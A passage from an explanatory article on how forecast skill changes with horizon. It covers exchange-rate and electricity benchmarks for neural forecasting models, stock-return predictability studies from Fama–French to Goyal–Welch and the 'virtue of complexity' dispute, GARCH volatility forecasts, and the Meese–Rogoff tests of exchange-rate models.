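| 24 | 0.953 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.935 |

At 24 days, the measured correlations lie between the two approximations, so a forecaster with no information about future changes could have matched them. The approximations fit poorly at 3 days. Under them, the gap between the correlation and 1 should be eight times as large at 24 days as at 3, but for LSTNet-Skip it was only 2.4 times as large.

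Part of the reason is probably that the models did badly at short horizons. If exchange rates follow a random walk, the autoregression's relative error of 0.0445 at 24 days implies an error of 0.0445/√8, or 0.016, for a no-change forecast at 3 days. The autoregression and LSTNet-Skip both had errors of about 0.023 at 3 days. A no-change forecast might have revealed this, but Lai and colleagues didn't include one. *Temporal Pattern Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shih, Sun and Lee, 2018) reports errors of 0.0174 at 3 days and 0.0444 at 24 on the same data with a different network, which is closer to square-root growth. The average also covers only eight currencies, so one unusual currency could lower it, and China kept the yuan nearly fixed for part of this period.

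*FinTSBridge* proposes a measure that avoids the problem by taking the rank correlation between the forecast and actual paths within each forecast window, then averaging over windows. A no-change forecast is a flat line, so it scores about zero however long the test. The best of 15 models scored 0.068 on the daily prices and trading volumes of 20 stock indices.

### From 96 to 720 steps

Later researchers forecast much further ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested forecasts of the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Several recent papers had adapted transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to long forecasts. Zeng and colleagues compared them with linear models, which calculate each future value as a weighted sum of past ones, and with a no-change forecast.

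These scores differ from Lai and colleagues' in two ways. Researchers first rescale each series by its average and standard deviation in the training data, which removes the pooling problem and makes an MSE of 1 equal to the variance of the series in the training period. They also average the squared error over every step up to the horizon, so the 720-step score for exchange rates covers the forecasts for days 1 through 720.

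If the series is a random walk, the no-change forecast's expected squared error is σ² at one step, 2σ² at two, and Hσ² at H steps. The average over all H steps is σ²(H + 1)/2, so the score should grow almost in proportion to the number of steps. The third column below applies this growth to the no-change forecast's score at 96 steps.

| Steps | Exchange rates: no change | Exchange rates: random-walk growth | Exchange rates: best Transformer | Electricity: linear model | Electricity: best Transformer |
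|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.271 | 0.153 | 0.201 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.281 | 0.460 | 0.169 | 0.214 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 1.195 | 0.203 | 0.246 |

The no-change forecast beat all five Transformers on exchange rates at every horizon. Its error followed the random-walk pattern closely up to 192 steps and was 37% above it at 720. Lasting trends in some currencies could explain the excess, since a steady drift adds an error that grows with the square of the horizon. The rows of the table also cover different dates, because a 720-day forecast must start at least 720 days before the data end.

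An experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests why the Transformers did so badly. When they shuffled the past exchange rates, the 96-step error of the best Transformer stayed at 0.16, while that of a linear model rose from 0.080 to 0.133. The Transformer's forecasts apparently did not depend on which value came last, although in a random walk the last value is the only one that helps predict future values.

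One linear model, DLinear, did beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin. It forecasts a moving average and the remainder separately, and it scored 0.643 at 720 steps, a skill of 22%. Later papers have not confirmed this. *FinTSBridge* lists DLinear at 0.839, slightly worse than no change. Even within Zeng and colleagues' paper, the score of a plain linear model at 720 steps varies between 0.763 and 0.964 across experiments.

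Such differences are unsurprising, because the test period is only about 1,517 days. It has room for 798 different 720-day forecasts, but at most two that don't overlap. All eight rates are also measured against the US dollar, so a single long rise or fall of the dollar can affect most of them at once.

On electricity, the linear model's error rose by 45% as the forecast horizon lengthened from 96 to 720 steps, while the no-change forecast's error on exchange rates grew tenfold. Zeng and colleagues also forecast the same 720 hours of electricity use from either the 96 hours just before them or the 96 hours before those. Using the older data, which ended four days earlier, raised the best Transformer's MSE by 6%, from 0.251 to 0.265, so most of what it had learned about electricity use was still valid four days later.

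However, 720 steps cover 30 days for electricity but about two years for exchange rates. If its error grew at the random-walk rate, the no-change forecast for exchange rates would have an MSE of about 0.026 over 30 days, far below the linear model's 0.203 for electricity. Exchange rates move little in a month compared with their spread over many years, so they still look easier to forecast when judged by MSE alone.

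### Skill on the two datasets

A fair comparison needs a suitable benchmark for each series. The no-change forecast is a poor benchmark for electricity because it repeats one hour's use for every other hour of the day. It scored about 1.6 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, worse than the training average would normally do. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) compared a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the last day, with linear models whose weights they calculated directly by least squares.

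| Series and steps | Benchmark | MSE of the benchmark | MSE of the linear model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | Seasonal-naive | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.59 |
| Electricity, 720 | Seasonal-naive | 0.367 | 0.203 | 0.45 |
| Exchange rates, 96 | No change | 0.081 | 0.084 | −0.04 |
| Exchange rates, 720 | No change | 0.810 | 0.916 | −0.13 |

Repeating the last week would probably be a harder benchmark to beat on electricity, since customers often use different amounts at weekends. But the contrast between the two series is large. The linear model still removes nearly half of the seasonal-naive error on electricity over a 30-day forecast, but has no positive skill on exchange rates at either horizon.

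Ait Yahia and colleagues also tried a much smaller model, which forecasts each hour only from the same hour on the previous 30 days. For a four-day forecast it has 120 weights, compared with 69,120 in the full linear model. On electricity, its MSE was 0.140, only 5% higher than the full model's, so most of the usable information lies in how much electricity customers used at the same hour on earlier days. On exchange rates, which have no daily cycle, the same kind of restriction raised the error by 25%.

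### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have changed these results only a little. On exchange rates, *Recovering Lost Details* (2026) and *CTIA-ODE* (2026) each compare ten methods, some of which appear in both papers. For electricity, the lowest errors come from *SAGE* (2026) and *Learning Temporal Dynamics with Derivative Representations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). The 2026 rows below show the lowest error any method achieved at each horizon.

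| Forecast | 96 steps | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates: no change | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.306 | 0.810 |
| Exchange rates: lowest of ten methods, September 2026 | 0.081 | 0.165 | 0.272 | 0.710 |
| Exchange rates: lowest of ten methods, October 2026 | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.301 | 0.788 |
| Electricity: linear model, 2022 | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.169 | 0.203 |
| Electricity: lowest of nine methods, August 2026 | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.195 |
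| Electricity: lowest error, November 2026 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.161 | 0.189 |

At 96 days, none of the methods in either comparison beat the no-change forecast. The best results at 336 and 720 days have a skill of 11% and 12%, but they are weak evidence because they were selected from many attempts on one short test period. The method with the lowest error at 336 days also had the highest error in its group at 96 days. Results at 720 days range from about 0.79 to 1.49 across methods in *MSAR* (2026). Economists have tested currency forecasts on much longer records and also find the no-change forecast hard to beat.

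On electricity, the lowest errors are about 7% below those of the 2022 linear model at both the 96-hour and 720-hour horizons. This improvement is more believable than the one on exchange rates because the test covers 321 customers and many repetitions of the daily cycle. It is small for four years of work on the same data, but the slow progress doesn't show how much lower the error could go.

### Criticism of the benchmark

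Several recent papers argue that differences of this size often come from the test set-up rather than the models. The amount of past data a model receives is one example. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite results for SparseTSF, a very small linear model, whose average MSE on electricity falls by 27%, from 0.222 to 0.163, when its input grows from 96 to 720 hours. An input of 96 hours doesn't include the same day of the previous week, so a model with the longer input can learn the weekly cycle directly.

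Electricity forecasting models differ in whether they have some parameters specific to each customer or treat all customers alike. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) tested four neural networks both ways on electricity use, forecasting 96 hours ahead. Customer-specific parameters lowered the MSE of all four by 3% to 16%. Papers often don't state which form they use, and Moretti and colleagues could identify it in some cases only by reading the code. A paper that compares a new model with customer-specific parameters to an older one without them may credit the improvement to the wrong part of the design.

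Ait Yahia and colleagues also found errors in the test code. Many projects had copied a fault that drops the last batch of test forecasts if it is incomplete, so the score depends on the batch size. In September 2026, at least five of the 16 projects whose current code they checked still did this by default. Such a fault could explain why the no-change forecast, which has no settings to vary, scores 0.823 at 720 days in one paper and 0.810 in others.

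Simple baseline forecasts would make many of these problems easier to spot. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that papers on these datasets almost never report a seasonal-naive forecast, and recommend adding one to every table. They treat the exchange rates as a negative control, a dataset in which a method that exploits repeating cycles should find none. According to *FinTSBridge*, researchers often drop the exchange rates or replace them with data on influenza-like illness, because exchange rates have no stable average or cycle and are harder to predict. Five of the eight usual datasets concern electricity, so an average over all eight mostly measures how well a model handles daily cycles.

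Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to relying on average error at all. They argue that researchers design models to lower the MSE slightly on a few datasets at four fixed horizons, and ask what has improved when it falls by 0.003. They would also judge forecasts by how well they preserve trends and seasonal patterns and whether they help with decisions. They suggest examining the errors of individual forecast windows too, because an average can hide a few periods in which every model failed. This would be especially useful for the exchange rates, where a few long currency movements can determine the score.

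*QuitoBench* (2026) takes its test series from traffic records of the payment platform Alipay and sorts them by the strength of their trend and seasonal pattern and by how forecastable they are. It contains similar numbers of series from all eight combinations of high and low values. Researchers can then see whether a model's advantage extends beyond strongly seasonal series, which they cannot tell from a single average over mostly electricity data.

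## Stock indices from one day to five years ahead

No model in the S&P 500 test described earlier beat a no-change forecast of the next day's close. Economists had reason to expect this long before anyone tried neural networks, because prices already reflect the forecasts people trade on.

### Why price changes are hard to forecast

Paul Samuelson argued in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015) that the price of a futures contract, which fixes today the price of a later delivery, is hard to forecast even when the price of the commodity is easy to forecast. Suppose wheat costs 250 dollars a tonne in June and everybody expects it to cost 200 in September, after the harvest. If a September futures contract traded at 230 in June, traders would sell it in the hope of gaining 30, and their selling would push its price down towards 200. The contract's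 price is therefore the average of the possible September prices, given what traders know in June.

In July the price will again be the average of the possible September prices, given what traders know by then. The change between June and July is a revision of the forecast, and nobody can predict a revision in advance. If traders in June expected to raise their forecast to 210 in July, they would already be forecasting 210. In symbols, where E_t is the expectation given the information at time t and S is the final price:

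E_t(price at t+1) = E_t(E_{t+1}(S)) = E_t(S) = price at t

The best forecast of the contract's price is therefore its current price. Samuelson later extended the argument to shares, whose price depends on the dividends investors expect.

Shareholders also want a reward for tying up their money and bearing risk. Samuelson's more general version allows for this with a constant average percentage gain, so the price moves randomly around a slow upward drift. The reward can also vary over time. If investors demand 8% a year in recessions and 4% in good times, returns will be predictably higher after recessions. Predictable returns alone therefore don't show that investors have made mistakes.

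Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information, because collecting and analysing it costs money. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would do the work that makes prices informative. Some predictability therefore has to remain, about enough to compensate the people who trade on it.

Any predictable patterns that remain in stock prices are unlikely to last. If shares always rose in the first week of January, investors who noticed would buy in December, which would raise the December price and shrink the January gain. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that stable patterns disappear in this way once many investors discover them. Electricity use is different, because a forecast of evening demand doesn't change when people cook.

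### Drift and volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and drift is their average. A volatility of 1% a day grows to about 16% over a year, while a drift of 0.02% a day grows to about 5%. Drift grows in proportion to the horizon and volatility only with the square root of the horizon, so drift matters more as the horizon lengthens.

| Horizon | Expected rise | Typical shock | Chance of a rise | Skill of a drift forecast against no change |
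|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02% | 1.0% | 51% | 0.0004 |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 4.6% | 54% | 0.008 |
| 1 year | 5% | 15.9% | 62% | 0.09 |
| 5 years | 25% | 35.5% | 76% | 0.33 |

These figures assume normally distributed returns and a forecaster who knows the drift. Even with 50 years of data, the standard error of the estimated drift is the annual volatility of 16% divided by √50, or 2.3 percentage points, so a true drift of 5% is hard to tell from one of 2% or 8%. Daily data don't make the estimate more precise, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last prices.

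Most tests of stock-return forecasts use the historical average return as the benchmark and measure whether any other information improves on it. The forecasts are usually of the excess return, the return above the interest rate on safe short-term government debt.

### Higher R-squared over longer periods

The best-known candidate for predicting stock returns is the dividend yield, a year's dividends divided by the share price. A high yield can mean that investors expect dividends to fall, or that they demand a high return and so will only pay a low price. In the second case, high returns should follow high yields.

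Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (1988) regressed US stock returns on the dividend yield for periods of one month to four years. The R-squared rose roughly in proportion to the length of the period. According to a later textbook, it never exceeded 2% for monthly returns but reached 14% for two-year and 26% for four-year returns. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, found the same pattern for 1926 to 2004, with an R-squared of 5% at one year and 21% at five.

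A higher R-squared over longer periods seems to contradict the rule that skill falls with the horizon. To see why it doesn't, suppose that each month's return equals its average, plus b times the dividend yield's present distance x from its own average, plus a shock. Suppose also that x is an autoregression with coefficient ρ. The forecast for the return k months ahead then differs from the average by b × ρ^(k−1) × x. Adding up the first K months gives

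b × x × (1 − ρ^K) / (1 − ρ)

If monthly returns are close to uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the K-month return is about K times the variance of one month's return. Dividing the variance of the forecast by the variance of the return gives

R²(K) = R²(1) × [(1 − ρ^K) / (1 − ρ)]² / K

When ρ is close to 1, the bracket is close to K, so the R-squared grows almost in proportion to the length of the period. The dividend yield hardly changes from month to month, so the forecasts for successive months are nearly the same. Their sum therefore grows in proportion to K, while the sum of the shocks, which partly cancel, grows only with √K.

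Boudoukh and colleagues estimate an annual ρ of 0.953 for the dividend yield, or about 0.996 a month. With a monthly R-squared of 0.4%, the formula gives these figures:

| Months ahead | R-squared for that month's return | R-squared for the total return up to then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0.37% | 4.6% |
| 24 | 0.33% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 0.25% | 19.0% |

Forecasts of a single month's return get worse the further ahead the month is, as the rule requires. The R-squared for the total return rises with the length of the period because each row has a different target. The rule still holds for a fixed target, so a forecast of the return from 2030 to 2034 should be better if made at the end of 2029 than a year earlier. The formula also implies that the R-squared would start to fall once the period exceeds about 26 years.

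Five-year returns have a standard deviation of 35.5%, and even a forecast with an R-squared of 19% would reduce the typical error only to 32%.

### Biases in long-horizon regressions

A 75-year record contains only 15 five-year returns that don't overlap. Researchers usually start a new one every year or every month, but two that start a year apart share four of their five years. In an abstract that appears in Quantpedia's *Problems with a Long Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson conclude that overlapping returns add only a little information, and that the usual corrections for overlap greatly overstate the statistical significance of the results.

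A second problem, which Robert Stambaugh analysed in 1999, arises because the dividend yield is calculated from the share price. When share prices jump, the return is high and the yield falls. In a short sample, the yield also appears to return to its average faster than it really does. If the yield starts high and then falls back, prices usually rose during the sample, so high yields will seem to have predicted high returns even if the rise was luck.

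The size of this bias is approximately

bias ≈ −(correlation of the two shocks) × (σ of return shocks / σ of yield shocks) × (1 + 3ρ) / T

where T is the number of observations. With the values that Boudoukh and colleagues estimate from annual data (a correlation of −0.71, standard deviations of 0.202 and 0.154, and ρ = 0.953), the bias over 75 years is about 0.048. Their simulations gave 0.055. The coefficient in the real data was 0.131, so roughly two fifths of it could come from the bias. Jonathan Lewellen argued in 2004 that the bias may be much smaller once researchers take the yield's high persistence into account.

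Boudoukh and colleagues then simulated 100,000 histories of 75 years each to see how R-squared would vary across horizons if returns were unpredictable. In these histories, the dividend yield was as persistent as in reality but had no effect on later returns. The estimated coefficients still rose or fell steadily with the horizon in 66% of the histories. Removing the Stambaugh bias reduced this share to 57%, so the bias was not the main cause. When the predictor had no persistence, the share was only 6%.

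The next table shows the R-squared at each horizon as a multiple of the one-year R-squared. The simulated averages leave out histories with a one-year R-squared below 0.5%.

| Period | Actual data, 1926–2004 | Simulations without predictability | Formula with true predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 3 years | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| 4 years | 3.51 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 5 years | 4.02 | 4.61 | 4.14 |

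R-squared rises with the horizon in almost the same way whether returns are truly predictable or the relationship is pure chance. Suppose shares happened to soar in a year when the dividend yield was high. The yield was probably high in the preceding years too, and the five-year returns that began in those years all include the same jump, so one lucky year counts about five times. The rise in R-squared therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from one-year returns, which nobody had considered remarkable.

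Boudoukh and colleagues also tested all five horizons jointly, and the dividend yield was not significant (p = 0.18). Two other predictors did pass the joint test, so the results don't prove that returns are unpredictable. These were the net payout yield, which adds share buybacks to dividends and subtracts new share issues, and the share of equity in companies' new financing. Long-horizon tests on exchange rates have the same biases.

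### Cochrane's reply

John Cochrane defended predictability in 2008 in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*. After a high dividend yield, returns have to be high, dividends have to grow slowly, or the yield has to stay high. In regressions on the logarithm of the yield, this links the coefficient for next year's return, b_r, to the coefficient for next year's dividend growth, b_d:

b_r − b_d ≈ 1 − 0.96φ

Here φ is the yield's persistence from one year to the next, and 0.96 reflects its average level. With φ at about 0.94, the coefficients for returns and dividend growth must differ by about 0.10. If the yield doesn't predict returns, it must predict dividend growth with a coefficient of about −0.10. In US data the coefficient for dividend growth is close to zero, so the coefficient for returns is about 0.10.

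Cochrane simulated histories in which returns were unpredictable. About 22% of them produced a return coefficient as large as the real one by chance, so the coefficient is only weak evidence that returns are predictable. Only about 2% had dividend growth as unpredictable as in the real data, which makes the unpredictability of dividends stronger evidence for predictable returns. The argument assumes that the dividend yield eventually returns to normal, which excludes a price bubble that keeps growing forever.

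Cochrane's simulations showed that even when the dividend yield truly predicts returns, forecasts based on it often do worse than the historical average, because the coefficient has to be estimated from past data.

### Out-of-sample tests

In a 2008 paper, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested regressions that forecast stock returns from many popular predictors. They re-estimated the regressions as time passed, using only earlier data, and compared each forecast with the average return up to that date. The historical average almost always did better.

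Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that no sensible investor would use every forecast from such a regression. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices, but the regression had estimated a negative coefficient and so forecast that shares would do worse than safe debt. Campbell and Thompson added two restrictions, replacing the forecast with the historical average when a coefficient had the opposite sign from the one theory predicts, and with zero when the forecast excess return was negative. They tested forecasts of the S&P 500 from 1927, or later where the data began later, to 2005. The out-of-sample figures below measure skill against the historical average.

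| Predictor | Monthly: in-sample R² | Monthly: out-of-sample | Monthly: with restrictions | Annual: in-sample R² | Annual: out-of-sample | Annual: with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 1.13% | −0.65% | 0.08% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Ten-year average earnings / price | 1.36% | 0.33% | 0.43% | 13.6% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Book value / market value | 0.61% | −0.43% | 0.00% | 8.3% | −3.4% | 1.4% |
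| Treasury bill rate | 0.86% | 0.52% | 0.55% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Consumption relative to wealth | 2.60% | −1.36% | 0.27% | 19.9% | −7.8% | −1.5% |

The consumption measure fits past data best but has the worst out-of-sample results. It has a short record and needs several coefficients, so estimation error outweighs any predictive value it adds.

Campbell and Thompson got better results in monthly data by using the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price directly as the return forecast, an even simpler method with no estimated coefficients. Its skill was 0.97% for monthly returns and 8.0% for annual ones. They chose these methods after seeing the whole historical record, so the results may overstate the methods' skill, although the valuation theory behind them dates from the 1960s.

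The results also got worse over time. For annual returns, the unrestricted regression on ten-year earnings had a skill of 12.5% in 1927–1956, 4.9% in 1956–1980 and −8.9% in 1980–2005. In the 1990s, share prices were so high relative to earnings and dividends that the regressions forecast very poor returns, but these came only after 2000. The version without estimated coefficients still had a skill of 1.3% in 1980–2005.

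Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, using the original 17 predictors and 29 newer ones from 26 papers published after 2008. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A small number still did reasonably well. Investors may have traded on the other patterns until they disappeared, as Timmermann and Granger would expect, or researchers may have tried so many variables that some fitted the early data by luck. Either way, the published accuracy of a new predictor is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

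### What a small R-squared is worth

An R-squared below 1% would be useless in most fields, but Campbell and Thompson show why it can matter to an investor. Their measure of comparison is the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Take an investor who wants a high average return but dislikes variance, with a strength of dislike γ. Without a forecast, the best fixed share of wealth to hold in stocks earns an average excess return of S²/γ. An investor with a forecast holds more stocks when the expected return is high and fewer when it is low, and earns

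(1/γ) × (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

When R² and the squared Sharpe ratio S² are both small, the forecast raises the investor's average excess return by a proportion of about R²/S². US stocks had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 from 1871 to 2005, so S² is 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% therefore raises the average excess return by about 36%. The next table applies the formula to an investor with γ = 3.

| Monthly R-squared | Correlation with returns | Reduction in RMSE | Average excess return per year |
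|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.43% | 0.07 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 5.1% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.32 would be modest for an electricity forecast, but for monthly stock returns it would raise an investor's average excess return more than tenfold. If a method this good became known, other investors would copy it until most of the profit was gone, so a large monthly R-squared usually points to a mistake in the test. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that the R-squared of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5%. Larger values are more believable for longer periods because S² also grows with the length of the period, and S² was 11.8% in annual data.

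Part of the higher return in the table is a reward for taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson therefore also calculated the risk-adjusted gain for an investor who could hold between 0% and 150% of wealth in stocks. Gains of half a percentage point a year were common, before trading costs. But some unrestricted forecasts left the investor much worse off. For annual forecasts from the regression on ten-year earnings, the loss in 1980–2005 was equivalent to 3.1% a year.

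### The dispute over very large models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, challenged the view that return forecasts should use few coefficients. They started with 15 standard predictors, including the dividend yield and last month's return. They calculated the sine and cosine of thousands of random weighted sums of these predictors, which produced up to 12,000 new variables. They then fitted a linear regression on all the new variables, in some cases to only 12 monthly returns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit 12 returns perfectly, so the method selects the set with the smallest coefficients or shrinks them further towards zero.

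"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" proves that, under its assumptions, adding more variables improves forecasts and trading results when the true relationship is unknown and complicated. In data from 1926 to 2020, trading on the forecasts raised the annual Sharpe ratio by up to 0.47 over holding the market. Yet most of the models had an out-of-sample R-squared well below zero.

A forecast can have negative skill and still be profitable. Suppose an unbiased forecast has a correlation of 0.07 with returns and varies half as much as they do. By Murphy's formula, its skill is 0.005 − 0.185, or −0.18, because it varies far too much for such a weak correlation. An investor can correct for this by making smaller trades and still profit from the correlation.

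Critics therefore looked at where the profit came from. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that with far more variables than observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with more weight on months whose predictors were more similar to today's. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months get the most weight. When the predictors fluctuate more, all past months look less similar and their weights shrink. The result is close to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen, but with smaller positions in turbulent times.

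Nagel built such a strategy, using weights that decline linearly over 12 months and dividing by the predictors' recent variance. After adjusting for market risk, its return was as high as the 12,000-variable model's and steadier, with a t-statistic of 3.7 against 2.4. Controlling for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the large model's extra return, and the rest was not statistically significant. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

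He also changed the return data so that rises tended to precede falls. A method that could find patterns in its training data should have stopped buying after rises, but the large model kept giving positive weights to recent returns and lost money. This is strong evidence that the model had not learned momentum from the real data, and that its form happened to suit the period.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion with a different benchmark, the average return over the same 12 months. The large model's out-of-sample R-squared against this benchmark was between −0.02 and zero. From 1975 to 2020, trading on the model gave a Sharpe ratio of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market. When Guo and colleagues replaced the predictors with blocks of predictor data from other, randomly chosen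 dates, the Sharpe ratio was usually higher than with the correct dates.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. The theory may well hold under its assumptions, but the critics have the better evidence on the narrower claim tested by Nagel and by Guo and colleagues, that these models extract useful information from the 15 predictors in 12 months of data. A model trained on a much longer period could compare today's conditions with similar ones decades earlier, although Nagel found the same momentum-like behaviour with training windows of five and ten years.

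### Forecasting volatility

Samuelson's argument concerns only the average price change. The size of changes can still be predictable, and in practice large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. A trader who knows that tomorrow will be turbulent still doesn't know whether to buy or sell shares, so trading in shares doesn't remove the pattern.

The standard model is GARCH, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986 on the basis of earlier work by Robert Engle. It calculates tomorrow's variance from a constant, today's variance and today's squared return. With typical weights of 0.90 on today's variance and 0.08 on today's squared return, the variance moves 2% of the way back to its long-run level each day. If that level corresponds to a volatility of 1%, the forecast for h days ahead is

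variance(h) = 1 + 0.98^(h−1) × (tomorrow's variance − 1)

Half of any unusual variance disappears in about 34 trading days. The table starts from a forecast market volatility of 2% for tomorrow and gives the highest R-squared possible under this model.

| Trading days ahead | Forecast volatility | R-squared for the true variance | R-squared for the squared return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
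| 5 | 1.94% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 1.73% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 1.36% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 252 | 1.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two columns differ because nobody observes the true variance directly. Prices can swing widely during a day and still end close to where they began, so a single squared return is a very noisy measure of that day's variance. Torben Andersen and Bollerslev showed this in 1998 with exchange rates. The same GARCH forecasts accounted for less than 5% of the variation in squared daily returns, but for about 40% to 50% of the variation in a better measure, the sum of squared five-minute returns over the day.

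How far ahead volatility appears predictable also depends on the test. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold (2000) assumed no particular model and checked only whether unusually large moves cluster in time. They found little predictability beyond ten or fifteen trading days in share, currency and bond markets. Their method ignores much of the information in the size of each move, so it may miss weak predictability at longer horizons. The GARCH figures probably overstate predictability, because they are calculated as if the model were correct and its weights were known.

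## Exchange rates from one hour to five years ahead

An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. As with shares, traders act on changes they can foresee, which leaves little to forecast over short periods. But their trading removes only predictable profits, and the profit from holding a currency includes the interest it earns. If US interest rates are 3 percentage points above Japanese ones, traders can expect the dollar to fall against the yen by 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, without being able to profit from it. In the late 1970s the dollar typically moved by 3.7% against the yen in a month, so a forecaster who knew about the expected fall would have had a skill of only about 0.005 against a no-change forecast.

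Economists still hoped to do better, because theory links exchange rates to money supplies, incomes, interest rates and prices. The main currencies began to float freely in 1973, and within a few years several models seemed to explain their movements well.

### The Meese–Rogoff test

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, checked whether these models also worked out-of-sample. They forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and an average of the dollar's rates weighted by trade. They tested three economic models:

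- The flexible-price model explains the exchange rate by the differences between the two countries' money supplies, real incomes and short-term interest rates.
- The sticky-price model adds expected inflation, because prices in shops adjust slowly.
- The third model also adds each country's accumulated trade balance.

Meese and Rogoff first fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They then added one month of data, fitted the models again and made new forecasts, repeating this until the data ended in June 1981.

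Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of the money supply and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict before using them to predict next year's exchange rate. If the models still failed, the difficulty of forecasting their inputs could not be the reason.

In the main comparison, none of the models had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast for any currency at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff suspected that unstable demand for money might be the cause of the models' failure, so they also tried versions with price levels in place of money supplies. The table gives the RMSE in percent, with the lowest error of the three modified models in the last column.

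| Dollar rate | No change, 1 month | No change, 6 months | No change, 12 months | 1-month error × √12 | Best of three models, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 | 10.98 | 15.25 |
| Yen | 3.70 | 11.58 | 18.31 | 12.82 | 20.55 |
| Pound | 2.56 | 6.45 | 9.96 | 8.87 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted | 1.99 | 6.09 | 8.65 | 6.89 | 9.45 |

At 12 months, even the best of the three had a skill between −0.19 and −0.52 relative to the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast's error was also 12% to 43% larger than if it had grown with the square root of the horizon, so movements in these years tended to continue. But the test period has room for only four non-overlapping 12-month forecasts, and a single long rise or fall of the dollar could produce this result.

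Meese and Rogoff also tried autoregressions, a random walk with drift, and a system of equations that uses all the variables to forecast each one. None beat the no-change forecast consistently, though some variants did well in certain cases. One autoregression had an error 4.8 percentage points lower for the yen at 12 months, but it did not do as well for the other currencies. With so many variants, a few successes are likely by chance.

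The models might have been right but forecast poorly because a few years of data were not enough to estimate their coefficients well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, therefore took a wide range of plausible coefficients from earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still did poorly up to 12 months ahead. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, recalls that they appeared to beat the no-change forecast at horizons of more than two years. He had expected the short-horizon result to disappear as more data accumulated and financial markets developed, and was surprised that it still held 25 years later.

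### How a sound model can imply a random walk

In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed that an exchange rate can be almost unpredictable even if the economic model behind it is correct. Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, explain the result with a model in which the exchange rate depends on a fundamental, x, such as the difference between two countries' money supplies. Both are in logarithms:

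exchange rate = (1 − b) × (x today + b × x expected next period + b² × x expected in two periods + …)

The discount factor b lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, the exchange rate depends heavily on values of x far in the future and hardly at all on its current value. Suppose b is 0.98 and everyone learns today that x will rise permanently by 10% next month. The exchange rate rises by 9.8% at once and by only another 0.2% next month, so even a perfect forecast of the rise in x is of little use for forecasting the exchange rate.

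The same happens when x is only partly predictable. Suppose each change in x equals φ times the previous change, plus a shock. The model then gives

change in exchange rate = [φ(1 − b) × previous change in x + shock] / (1 − bφ)

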